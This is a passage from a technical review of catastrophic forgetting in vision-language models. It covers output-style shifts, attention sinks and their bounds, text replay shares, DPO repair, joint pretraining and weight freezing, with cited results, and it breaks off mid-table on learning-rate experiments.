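Sometimes a model still has an ability it seems to have lost, and only what it tends to say has changed. *SEFE*, a study of VLMs that learn a series of visual tasks, distinguishes superficial from essential forgetting. In superficial forgetting, later training changes the model's answer style so much that its replies are unusable, though it may still have the knowledge. In essential forgetting, the model loses the knowledge.

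The clearest evidence for a shift in output comes from Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, a finished VLM, on five visual tasks in turn, including counting objects and answering medical questions. After each task, they tested it on eight general benchmarks that it had not trained on. All eight involve images, so any conclusion about text-only skills is by analogy.

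When Zhu and colleagues updated the whole model, training on counting lowered the average benchmark score from 0.76 to 0.63. Training on medical questions then raised it to 0.74, although those questions had little in common with the benchmarks. Scores also recovered after counting when the researchers changed the order of the tasks. An unrelated task should not be able to restore erased skills so quickly, so training on counting probably had not erased most of them.

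Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model had become biased towards the answer format of the counting task. To measure this, they had it write captions for 100 images and recorded how strongly it leaned towards numbers at each position:

$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{I}\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|}\max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I)$$

In this formula, $I$ is an image, $\hat{y}$ is the caption the model writes for it, and $C$ is a list of 38 number tokens, such as "2" and "three". The measure takes the probability of the most likely number token at each position, then averages these probabilities over the positions in each caption and over all the captions.

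Across training checkpoints and methods, benchmark scores tended to be lower when number bias was higher. The rank correlation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the two sets of values were in exactly opposite order. The bias also appeared in captions. Before training, the model described one photograph as a pair of knitted boots with orange soles. After training on counting, one version began its caption by stating that there were two boots. It still recognised the boots but treated a request for a description as a counting question.

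A correlation over the course of training is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that change steadily will correlate. The recovery strengthens the case, since the number bias fell again as the scores rose. Zhu and colleagues also added a penalty for departing from the earlier model's output probabilities, which preserved most of the benchmark performance. The recovery was still incomplete. They suggest that the medical task introduced smaller biases of its own, but some of the remaining loss could also be essential forgetting.

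Text-only experiments point to the output layer too. This layer holds one vector, called an output embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. When a model trains on an example, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score $z_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = \text{correct token}]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training therefore pushes down the score of every token except the correct one. A token that never appears in the training answers is only ever pushed down. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates much of the forgetting in text-only models in the output embeddings of these absent tokens. The same could happen to tokens common in program code when a VLM trains on short English answers, though that study did not test VLMs.

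An output shift would explain several patterns in the text results. Format-sensitive scores would fall most because they depend on exactly which tokens the model writes. Scoring multiple-choice answers by likelihood would often hide the problem, as it did in Colasurdo and colleagues' experiment for a model that could produce only blank space. An output shift would also fit the sudden IFEval loss in the 3B image run, because a model can learn a new answer style quickly.

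A superficial loss can still be harmful. A model that reaches the right number on GSM8K but writes it in the wrong place may still be able to do the arithmetic. But IFEval tests whether a model keeps to the requested form, so an unwanted change of style is a real loss there until further training or a different prompt corrects it.

### Attention to the text around an image

In *Wings*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the attention layers. A prompt for a VLM often has text before and after an image, and the image can take up hundreds of positions in between. The researchers suspected that image training makes the model concentrate on those positions and changes how it handles the text after the image.

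For each layer $l$, they added up the attention that all tokens give to the text before the image, and did the same for the text after it:

$$A^{l}_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{before}} a^{l}_{ij}, \qquad A^{l}_{\text{after}} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{after}} a^{l}_{ij}$$

This gives two curves across the layers of the network. In models with good text-only scores, attention to text tended to rise through the early layers and then fall, both before and after the image. In models that had lost more text ability, the curve for the text after the image departed from this pattern. Zhang and colleagues summarised the difference as

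$$\text{attention shift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(A_{\text{before}}, A_{\text{after}})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two curves and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The result is 0 if the curves have the same shape, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are exact opposites. Across more than 100 VLMs that they trained, a larger attention shift went with a larger loss on text-only tests.

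This observation is useful because it covers many models, but it does not establish a cause. The researchers measured attention on prompts that contained an image, while the text skills in question apply to prompts without one. A more disruptive training run could both change attention around images and damage text skills, without one causing the other. The measure also compares only the shapes of the two curves. If the text after an image received half as much attention in every layer, the curve would keep its shape and the attention shift would be zero.

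Zhang and colleagues then added separate attention modules for images and text, and the model kept more of its text ability. This fits their explanation, but the improvement may not have come from correcting the attention shift. The new modules changed more than that shift, and a lower learning rate also helped preserve text skills in their tests.

### What an attention sink is

Choi and colleagues propose a different attention-based explanation, which applies directly to prompts without images. Because a head's attention must be distributed over some tokens, many heads place most of it on one early position, often the first token, regardless of what that token is. This position, called an attention sink, absorbs attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant tokens.

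Attention sinks are common and usually remain after training on text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks in 88% of the attention heads in a model called Jamba. It also compared several models before and after text instruction tuning and found little change in where sinks occur.

Choi and colleagues argue that image training weakens sinks, and that format-sensitive tasks suffer most because, unlike recalling facts, they need steady attention to exact words in the prompt. Their measure of how firmly a language model's sinks are established before any image training is called Sink Strength:

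$$S = \operatorname*{median}_{\text{layer, head, query}} \; \log\frac{a_{\text{sink}}}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}}$$

For each head and each query token, $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the share of attention on the position that receives the most. The formula converts this share into log-odds, so $S = 0$ means that the sink typically receives half of the attention. Sink Strength is 2.36 for Qwen3-8B (91% of attention), 1.18 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (76%), and 0.24 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (56%).

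Measuring $S$ for a model of this size takes 15 short prompts and about eight seconds on one GPU. The calculation uses roughly the last ten layers, where sinks are strongest. When Choi and colleagues used only the first third of the layers, $S$ had almost no relationship with later IFEval losses.

### How a weight change can weaken a sink

Let $\ell_p = Q \cdot K_p / \sqrt{d}$ be the raw score, or logit, that a head gives position $p$ before converting the scores into shares. The query $Q = W_q x_q$ and the key $K_p = W_k x_p$ come from the inputs for the current token and for the token at position $p$. Suppose image training changes each logit by $\delta_p$. If all the logits rose by the same amount, the shares would stay the same. What matters is how much the other positions gain on the sink, so Choi and colleagues define two quantities for each head and query:

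$$G = \log\frac{a_{\text{sink}}}{1-a_{\text{sink}}}, \qquad B = \max_{p \ne \text{sink}} |\delta_p - \delta_{\text{sink}}|$$

$G$ is the sink's lead before image training, and Sink Strength is the median of $G$. $B$ is the largest change in the gap between the sink and any other position.

Their theorem limits how large $B$ can be when training changes $W_q$ and $W_k$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in operator norm. In a model with no further normalisation of queries and keys, and leaving out terms in $\varepsilon^2$,

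$$B \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\;\|x_q\|\,\big(\|W_q\| + \|W_k\|\big)\max_{p \ne \text{sink}}\big(\|x_{\text{sink}}\| + \|x_p\|\big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The limit grows with the length of the input vectors. This matters because the hidden state at a sink typically has a few extremely large entries, so a small change in the weights can have an unusually large effect there.

Some newer models, including Qwen3, add a step called per-head QK-RMSNorm. Each head divides its query by the root mean square of the query's own entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma_q$. It does the same to the keys with $\gamma_k$. The limit then becomes

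$$B \le c\,\varepsilon\;\Gamma_q\,\Gamma_k\;\frac{m_q + m_k}{m_q\, m_k}$$

where $\Gamma_q$ and $\Gamma_k$ are the largest absolute values among the learned scales for queries and for keys, and $m_q$ and $m_k$ are the smallest ratios of output size to input size that the two matrices produce on the test prompts. The length of the input has disappeared. Doubling $x_q$ doubles both the query and the number the head divides it by, so the result doesn't change.

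Both are upper limits, so they don't prove that per-head normalisation makes the actual change smaller. The layers also normalise each token's hidden state before computing queries or keys, which removes much of the sink's extra size and leaves only the part that comes from that step's learned scales. The theorem covers a single layer and assumes its inputs stay fixed, whereas image training changes every layer at once.

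The Allen Institute's Olmo-3 normalises all the heads in a layer together, so a head whose queries are smaller than the other heads' still has smaller queries afterwards. This makes its logits smaller, which reduces the sink's lead. Choi and colleagues use this to explain why Olmo-3 has weak sinks even before image training. A sink received more than 88% of the attention in only 8.5% of Olmo-3's measurements, compared with 58% for Qwen3-8B.

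### From the lead to the surviving sink

A second result gives the largest share of attention that can end up outside the sink. After training, the odds against the sink are

$$\frac{1 - a'_{\text{sink}}}{a'_{\text{sink}}} = \sum_{p \ne \text{sink}} e^{\ell_p - \ell_{\text{sink}}}\, e^{\delta_p - \delta_{\text{sink}}} \le e^{B} \sum_{p \ne \text{sink}} e^{\ell_p - \ell_{\text{sink}}} = e^{B - G}$$

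so these odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^B$. Solving for the share of attention outside the sink gives

$$1 - a'_{\text{sink}} \le \sigma(B - G), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For example, if $G = 3.0$ and $B = 0.4$, 4.7% of the attention falls outside the sink before training, and at most $\sigma(-2.6)$, or 6.9%, does afterwards. Choi and colleagues computed the share directly for the worst possible change of this size and also got 6.9%, so the limit can't be any tighter.

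The next table applies the formula to the median values of $G$ and $B$ for six VLMs. The last column shows the average share of attention that the VLM itself places on the first token.

| VLM | Normalisation of queries and keys | $G$ | $B$ | Most attention outside the sink | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Per head | 2.36 | 2.06 | 43% | 70% |
| InternVL3.5 | Per head | 2.36 | 2.47 | 53% | 74% |
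| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 1.44 | 2.53 | 75% | 50% |
| InternVL3 | None | 1.18 | 3.40 | 90% | 0.005% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 1.18 | 5.01 | 98% | 3% |
| Molmo2-O | Whole layer | 0.24 | 3.25 | 95% | 25% |

Under the formula, attention outside the sink can rise from 9% to at most 43% in Qwen3-VL, so the sink would keep most of the attention. In Qwen2.5-VL, it can rise from 24% to as much as 98%, which would leave almost no attention on the sink.

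These figures illustrate the bound but don't test it. The formula holds for each head and query separately, while the table combines medians over many of them. Choi and colleagues also calculated $B$ from the attention shares after training, so the inequality must hold for each measurement, whatever caused the change. $B$ includes changes in the layer's inputs as well as in $W_q$ and $W_k$, so the figures don't test the theorem either.

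The table gives only mixed support to the idea that per-head normalisation limits $B$. The value for InternVL3.5, which has this normalisation, is almost the same as for LLaVA-OneVision, which doesn't. Much of the difference between the two models comes from the stronger sinks that InternVL3.5's reference LLM already had.

### How well Sink Strength predicts the loss

Across these six VLMs, a higher Sink Strength in the reference LLM goes with a smaller IFEval loss. The rank correlation is 0.97 on IFEval and between 0.88 and 0.97 on the other three format-sensitive tasks. When Choi and colleagues fitted a straight line to five of the models and predicted the sixth, the average error on IFEval was 2.5 points, versus 4.4 points for guessing the average.

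Six pairs are very few, with only four different values of $S$ because some share a reference LLM. Choi and colleagues extended the IFEval comparison to 17 pairs and found a correlation of 0.88. This result is more convincing, but 13 of the 17 pairs use Qwen language models.

Their published values can also be used to check whether $S$ does more than identify the models with per-head normalisation. Among the 11 pairs without it, the rank correlation is still about 0.82, so Sink Strength does seem to separate riskier from safer models in that group. Among the six pairs with it, the correlation is −0.34, but this means little because four of them have the same $S$.

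$S$ can't predict what a particular training recipe will do. Ovis2-8B, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have the same reference model and the same $S$, but Ovis2-8B lost about twice as much on IFEval as the other two. A developer could still use $S$ as a quick warning when choosing a language model, provided they run a full set of text tests on the model after image training.

### Problems with the attention-sink explanation

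Per-head normalisation may be a good predictor without being a cause. The models that use it belong to the Qwen3 generation, which also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data, tokenizer and use of reinforcement learning. The later training of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also included reinforcement learning, which could have restored some instruction following. Choi and colleagues compared successive models from the same developer, which rules out some differences between companies but does not rule out any of these other explanations.

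The timing in the matched 3B experiment is the most serious problem. If weaker sinks caused the loss, $S$ should fall before or along with the IFEval score.

| Training step | IFEval, images | $S$, images | IFEval, text only | $S$, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 0.54 | 53.1 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 | 34.2 | 0.35 | 55.3 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 39.7 | 0.24 | 54.3 | 0.58 |
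| 7,000 | 42.3 | 0.19 | 55.3 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 0.20 | 55.8 | 0.58 |

In the image run, IFEval fell by 23 points in the first 1,000 steps while the sinks became stronger. The sinks then weakened as the score partly recovered. Over the ten checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 10,000, the rank correlation between $S$ and IFEval is −0.83, the opposite of what the explanation would suggest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that $S$ predicts the state a run settles into, not when the loss occurs. $S$ may still be a useful predictor of that state, but the weakening of the sinks can't have caused a loss that came before it. A rapid shift in answer style fits this run better.

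The amount of damage doesn't closely follow the state of the attention sink either. InternVL3 gives almost none of its attention to the first token and LLaVA-OneVision gives half, yet their IFEval losses differ by only one point. InternVL3's sink may simply have moved to another position, in which case attention on the first token is a poor measure of whether a sink survives. Each VLM also gave the first token nearly the same attention on prompts it passed as on prompts it failed.

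Adding the measured change $B$ to the prediction lowers its rank correlation with IFEval losses over the six pairs from 0.97 to 0.89. It should have improved the prediction, since a sink's survival depends on both $G$ and $B$. With so few models, the drop could be chance, but it does not support the second half of the mechanism.

The explanation also depends on the assumption that image training largely preserves scores on tests of knowledge and comprehension. This is true of the released models that Choi and colleagues tested, but not of every training run. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B on images with a standard recipe, it lost 9.7 points on MMLU and 13.3 on a high-school reading test, but only 5.4 on GSM8K.

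Two experiments altered the normalisation directly. In the first, Choi and colleagues flattened the ten largest learned scales per layer in each of three normalisation steps in Qwen3-VL. They believe these large scales strengthen the sinks. Flattening all three sets together lowered the IFEval score by 44 points, while the drops from flattening each set separately added up to only 20. The large scales clearly matter to the finished model, and one set can partly make up for the loss of another. But the experiment doesn't show that image training damages the scales, and flattening them may have harmed the model in ways unrelated to sinks.

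In the second, they inserted per-head normalisation into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before image training, to see whether it would protect a model that had trained without it. The altered model scored 11 on IFEval at the first checkpoint and stayed behind the unaltered version throughout training. Developers therefore can't simply add normalisation just before image training. The result is weak evidence about models that have normalisation from the start, because inserting it changes the attention scores immediately, before the other weights can adapt.

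Experiments that freeze parts of a network leave it unclear how much attention contributes to the loss of text skills. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the attention weights of LLaVA-OneVision on their five visual tasks, its average on the general image benchmarks fell by 0.6 points, compared with 15.7 when they trained only the feed-forward weights. This is hard to reconcile with damage that comes mainly from the query and key matrices. However, the model had already been trained on images, they ran no text-only tests, and there are about seven times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights.

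In text-only models, *A Deafening Silence* found that freezing the attention weights during training on Korean instructions reduced forgetting by 43% in a model with 410 million weights and by 30% in one with 1.4 billion. These figures don't isolate attention's contribution, because freezing the attention weights also prevents the changes they would have caused in the output layer. The shares measured for different parts of a model can therefore add up to more than 100%.

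A direct test would intervene only on the sinks during image training. Choi and colleagues suggest turning off per-head normalisation while Qwen3 trains on images, to see whether its IFEval score collapses. They also suggest blocking the parts of each update to $W_q$ and $W_k$ that act on the sink. If their explanation is right, this should preserve instruction following. They have not yet run either experiment.

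## Keeping text in the training data

Text replay addresses the gap in the training objective described above by mixing text-only examples into the image training. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at text, its loss on the text examples rises, and training pushes the weights back.

### How replay changes the loss

Let $\lambda$ be the weight that text examples carry in the loss. Training then minimises

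$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{image}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{text}}(\theta)$$

If the replayed text resembles the starting LLM's training data, the slope of the text loss is close to zero at the start, so replay has little effect. Once image training has moved the weights by $\Delta$, the slope is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix from the previous section. Replay therefore pulls the weights back towards their original values more strongly as they move further away, and most strongly in the directions where a change raises the text loss most.

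A single weight shows how much the share matters. Suppose the image loss pushes that weight with a constant slope $s$, and the text loss has curvature $h$ along it. The weight stops moving when the two forces balance:

$$(1-\lambda)\,s = \lambda h \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{s}{h}, \qquad \text{added text loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}h\Delta^2 = \frac{s^2}{2h}\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

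Raising $\lambda$ from 6% to 25% reduces the added text loss by 96%, so raising it further to 75% can remove little more. These numbers only illustrate why a modest amount of text can help a lot, because real training usually ends before the weights settle and the slope of the image loss changes during training.

The weight $\lambda$ usually differs from the share of examples, because only answer tokens count towards the loss. If a training program averages over all the answer tokens in a batch, then

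$$\lambda = \frac{p\,\ell_{\text{text}}}{p\,\ell_{\text{text}} + (1-p)\,\ell_{\text{image}}}$$

where $p$ is the share of text-only examples and $\ell$ is the average answer length. With text answers of 200 tokens and image answers of 50, a 6% share of examples would carry 20% of the loss. The share of all tokens processed is much lower, because every image takes up hundreds of positions. Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *MLAN*, trained on a mixture in which 6% of the examples were text-only, and their token counts imply that those examples made up only about 2% of the tokens. The shares below count examples unless stated otherwise.

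### Why builders replay substitute text

The ideal text for replay would be a sample of the starting LLM's own training data. *VILA* considered this, but companies usually keep that data private even when they publish the weights. It is also unclear how to pick a small, representative sample from trillions of tokens. Most developers therefore use public text-instruction datasets.

Training on public text instructions shifts the model towards a new set of answers as well as back towards its old abilities. In Choi and colleagues' text-only control run, described earlier, this training lowered the model's IFEval score by 4 points. Replaying even a large amount of such data may therefore leave some of the loss in place.

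Replay also most directly protects the skills and languages it contains. Xia and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 did badly on Chinese exam questions because its training data included little Chinese. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested replay for a similar gap in Basque. The researchers added text-only instructions, 80% of them in Basque, until they made up 17% of the training set. This reduced the model's drop in performance on Basque text tests and improved its answers about images in Basque. The researchers suspect that they used too little text for a full recovery on the text tests.

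### Early evidence from VILA

*VILA* updated the weights of Llama 2 7B in two stages, first on large collections of images with text and then on visual instructions. In some runs, it added one million text-only instructions to the second stage.

| Image data in the first stage | Instructions in the second stage | MMLU | Average visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | None | 46.0 | |
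| Captions | Visual | 28.8 | 51.1 |
| Web pages | Visual | 40.7 | 68.7 |
| Web pages and captions | Visual | 40.2 | 69.0 |
| None | Text | 51.2 | |
| Web pages | Visual and text | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| Web pages and captions | Visual and text | 50.9 | 72.3 |

Adding text instructions raised MMLU by about 11 points and also improved the visual scores. The fairest baseline is Llama 2 tuned on the same text, which scored 51.2 on MMLU. Retention was about 100% relative to that baseline, but would be 112% relative to the original Llama 2, because text instruction tuning alone raised the score by five points.

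*VILA* concludes that the text skills had been hidden rather than forgotten. The recovery is consistent with a shift in output, since a million examples are very few compared with Llama 2's pretraining data. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still write code or follow exact instructions. The runs with text also had more training data in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text share.

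The captions averaged 23 tokens per image, while the web pages averaged 123 and kept the images in their original places in the text. When the developers split the pages into separate pairs of an image and its matching passage, the MMLU score fell to 32.4. A whole page contains long stretches of text that the model can predict mostly from earlier text, so training on it works partly as text replay.

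### Shares in published models

The SMAR paper reports text shares of 2.5% for its own models and 6.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Its unprotected Mixtral model and LLaVA-1.5-13B both retained about 82% of their language ability. This comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of the text share, because the two models also differ in starting LLM, architecture and image data.

The amount of text may not have differed. Xia and colleagues combined the whole LLaVA-1.5 mixture, including its 40,000 text conversations, with about a million other examples. Those conversations make up 2.5% of the combined 1.6 million examples, so the smaller share of text seems to come entirely from adding image data.

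Other developers have used much more text. Xia and colleagues put the share of text at about 20% in DeepSeek-VL2 and VITA, two VLMs that also use a mixture of experts. Tu and colleagues list the instruction-tuning shares for more models, including 14.3% for LLaVA-OneVision's single-image stage, 22.0% for one stage of Eagle 2, 23.8% for Cambrian-1 and about 50% for Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba also kept text-only data in Qwen3-VL's pre-training.

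Models trained on a larger share of text don't reliably lose less language ability. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-VL lost more on IFEval than LLaVA-OneVision, which has a much smaller reported share of text. The amount of image training, the quality of the text and the choice of starting LLM could all matter more than the share of text.

### An experiment that varies the share

Tu and colleagues provide better evidence because they kept the total at 186,000 examples and drew them from the same two datasets, one of text tasks and one of image tasks. They used the LLaVA architecture with two of Meta's language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are averages over eight text tests and five image tests.

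| Text share | Tokens processed (millions) | 3B, text | 3B, images | 8B, text | 8B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | | 58.8 | 42.6 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| 0% | 122.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| 6% | 117.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 25% | 101.5 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| 75% | 60.1 | 64.5 | 59.1 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 64.9 | 47.0 | 72.1 | 52.6 |

The first row also gives the starting LLMs' text scores, because only the connector had changed by then. Training on images alone lowered both text averages by more than three points. When text made up 6% of the data, the smaller model matched its starting score and the larger one scored a point below its own. At 25%, both models scored higher than they had at the start.

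Image scores were highest in mixtures that contained a lot of text. For the 8B model, raising the share of text from zero to 25% raised the image average by almost eight points, even though the model trained on a quarter fewer images. For the 3B model, Tu and colleagues raised the share in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The first step sharply improved both the text and image averages. After that, text scores kept rising, while image scores peaked and then fell slightly.

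However, these gains reflect new learning as well as retention, because neither starting LLM had been instruction-tuned. The 3B model scored 24.1 on MMLU before tuning, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing, and 49.0 after tuning with 75% text. It must have learned how to answer the questions, since 140,000 instructions are unlikely to have taught it that much about 57 subjects.

Forgetting is easier to see on CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension about everyday events, because both models did well on it before tuning. The 8B model's score fell from 76.7 to 59.5 when 6% of the training examples were text. It fell to 64.4 with 25% text and stayed at 76.7 with 75%, so a quarter was far from enough to prevent the loss.

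The text tests were all multiple-choice or true-or-false and didn't cover maths, programming or following formatting instructions. The best share of text for those skills could be quite different. Tu and colleagues also started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, which raised the text average from 64.5 to 67.7 and the image average from 59.1 to 61.0. They did this only with a text-heavy mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how much text an instruction-tuned model needs.

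### What replay costs

The compute required depends on whether text replaces image examples or is added to them. In Tu and colleagues' data, a text example takes about 204 tokens and an image example about 656, so replacing images with text reduces compute. The run with 75% text processed about half as many tokens as the run with 6%. A developer who keeps every image and adds enough text to reach a 20% share would process about 8% more tokens at these lengths. Long documents or worked solutions to maths problems would add more tokens.

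High-quality text can be harder to obtain than compute, and Xia and colleagues cite the cost of acquiring it as one reason for seeking an alternative to replay. Developers also have to decide which skills the text should cover, and a skill they leave out may decline unnoticed until users complain.

At a fixed training budget, more text leaves less room for images. Tu and colleagues' image scores fell only slightly until they removed images completely, but their tests did not cover captioning or reading text in pictures. Those tasks probably require more training images than general questions do, so a 75% text share may be too high for a model built to read documents.

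### Repair with preference data

Some developers repair the model after image training instead. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, collected 5,000 questions about images with competing answers. Google's Gemini model rated the answers on five measures of quality. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, here its ratings.

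Li and colleagues tried several ways of training on these ratings, including ordinary supervised training and training only on the best answers. Their main result comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

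Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss discourages the model from moving away from the frozen copy.

The text skill that returned was general conversational quality. Li and colleagues measured it with MT-Bench, in which a strong language model gives replies in two-turn conversations a grade out of ten. Vicuna, the starting LLM, scored 6.57, LLaVA scored 5.99, and the model after DPO scored 6.73, so DPO recovered 128% of the loss. Scores on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, two tests of open-ended conversation about images, also rose by 4.9% and 6% respectively.

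Surprisingly, training on questions about images restored a text skill. Five thousand examples are too few to teach a model much new knowledge, so LLaVA probably still had most of the ability it needed, but its output had shifted to a poorer style.

However, the objective rewards the qualities that Gemini rated highly and does not refer to Vicuna. The MT-Bench judge may also score many of these qualities highly, so a model could score above Vicuna while still being worse at skills the ratings did not cover. A single MT-Bench average can't show whether the model has regained its skill at exact formatting or competition maths. IFEval and MATH-500 would test those more directly.

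### Training on text and images from the start

In joint pretraining, a model trains from scratch on both text and multimodal data, so it never has a long text-only phase whose results later training can overwrite.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong measured how this affects text skills. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text plus different amounts of image-text data (captioned pictures and web documents). The table shows the results for the largest size, which uses 3 billion weights per token. The last column shows the estimated increase in total compute each mixture needs to reach the same text loss as text-only training, based on curves fitted across the model sizes.

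| Image-text tokens (billions) | Average of 16 text tests | Extra compute to match text-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.77 | |
| 25 | 45.50 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 45.21 | 9.8% |
| 75 | 46.03 | 16.9% |

The text scores show no sign of a loss. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so those with image data had up to 30% more training in total. With a fixed compute budget, adding image-text data means less training on text, and the last column gives an estimate of the extra compute needed to make up for this. The estimates are smaller than the 10%, 20% and 30% needed to process the added data, probably because captions and web documents also teach some language.

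In October, the same group tested whether the images themselves affect text skills. For *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they trained matched pairs of models on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion image-text tokens. One model in each pair received the images. The other received the same captions and documents in the same order, but with an identical blank vector in place of every piece of every image. Sequence lengths and all training settings were the same.

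The largest model averaged 46.33 on 15 text tests when trained with images and 45.75 when trained without them. Across model sizes and compute budgets, blanking out the images changed the text loss by between −0.10% and +0.13%, with an average close to zero. The clearest difference was in spatial reasoning tasks written entirely in words, where the model trained with images averaged 44.25 and the one trained without them averaged 39.87.

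Scores on individual tests differed by more than the overall average did. The model with images scored 4.2 points lower on BBH but 4.3 points higher on SocialIQA. Neither difference is strong evidence of a real effect, because each condition had only one training run per size and the BBH score of the model with images fell by 2.8 points between its last two checkpoints. The two papers also appear to share a training run, since the October model with images has the same scores throughout training as the July model with 75 billion image-text tokens.

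The October experiment removes the images and keeps the words, which makes it close to the control missing from work on visual instruction tuning. Its result suggests that visual content does not in itself harm text skills. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) provides further evidence by comparing a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models given another 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. Adding video slightly improved text prediction on one of its test sets. The paper suggests that the losses in other mixtures may have come from the unusual style of image captions, and *VILA* gave the same explanation for the damage from caption training.

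This evidence applies only partly to training that starts from a finished LLM. About three quarters of the tokens in the October runs were plain text, so both models kept training on language throughout. Neither model was instruction-tuned, so the researchers could not usefully measure whether images harm instruction following. The results do not rule out an effect of visual content when an instruction-tuned model is trained mostly on images.

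Joint pretraining still requires choosing how much of the data is text. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 90% text sequences scored closer to a text-only model on language, while one trained on 70% was better at answering questions about images. The researchers used 70% in their main experiments and accepted a slight loss on text. With image data fixed at 10%, visual understanding was best when training included images from the first step.

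The type of image data matters too. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter language model on 90% text and 10% image data, starting after the model had completed 80% of its text training. Replacing some of the captions with image instructions seemed to improve text scores but made the finished model worse at visual tasks. The paper therefore recommends saving image instructions for a separate stage at the end.

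The main obstacle to joint pretraining is that it takes hundreds of billions of tokens of text and enough compute to train a language model from scratch. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, required only a finished LLM and about 1.2 million examples. Even a jointly trained model usually goes through instruction tuning afterwards, and if that stage contains mostly images, its developers have to decide again whether to replay text.

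## Limiting which weights may change

Text replay counteracts changes that image training has already made to the weights. Developers can also restrict those changes directly, by freezing some weights or penalising updates to them. These methods need little or no text data, but they can limit what the model learns about images.

### Freezing the language model

The most restrictive option is to freeze the whole language model and train only the connector, the image encoder or both. As in the alignment stage, the model's answers to text-only prompts then stay the same, so retention is 100% and any difference in a text score must come from the test settings.

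Limiting which weights may change also weakens visual learning. Srivastava and colleagues note that designs with a frozen language model, such as InstructBLIP, perform worse than LLaVA. The connector also learns little on its own. When Zhu and colleagues taught five visual tasks in turn to LLaVA-OneVision, an already trained VLM, training only the connector improved each new task by an average of 2.3 points, while training the language model improved it by 31.8. Training only the image encoder gained 9.6 points but lowered the average on eight general image benchmarks by 10.8, so a VLM can forget a lot about images even when its language abilities stay intact.

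Freezing the language model for only part of training does not guarantee that it will keep its language abilities. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models trained on text, images and audio, the loss on text rose gradually during multimodal training. Freezing everything except the embeddings at the start delayed the rise but did not prevent it.

### Lowering the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so lowering it limits how much all of them change. The first run in *Apertus 1.5* used twice the peak rate of the previous version. Returning to the previous version's rate slowed the rise in text loss but did not stop it.

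Li, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Tsinghua report a more optimistic result in *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (2026). They trained a finished VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to pick the right label from four options for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They then tested the model on other kinds of image and other kinds of question. LoRA, in the third row below, trains small matrices added to the frozen weights.

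| Part trained and learning rate | Accuracy on the trained task | Change on the same question with new kinds of image | Change on new questions with new kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, $10^{-5}$ | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, $10^{-6}$ | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
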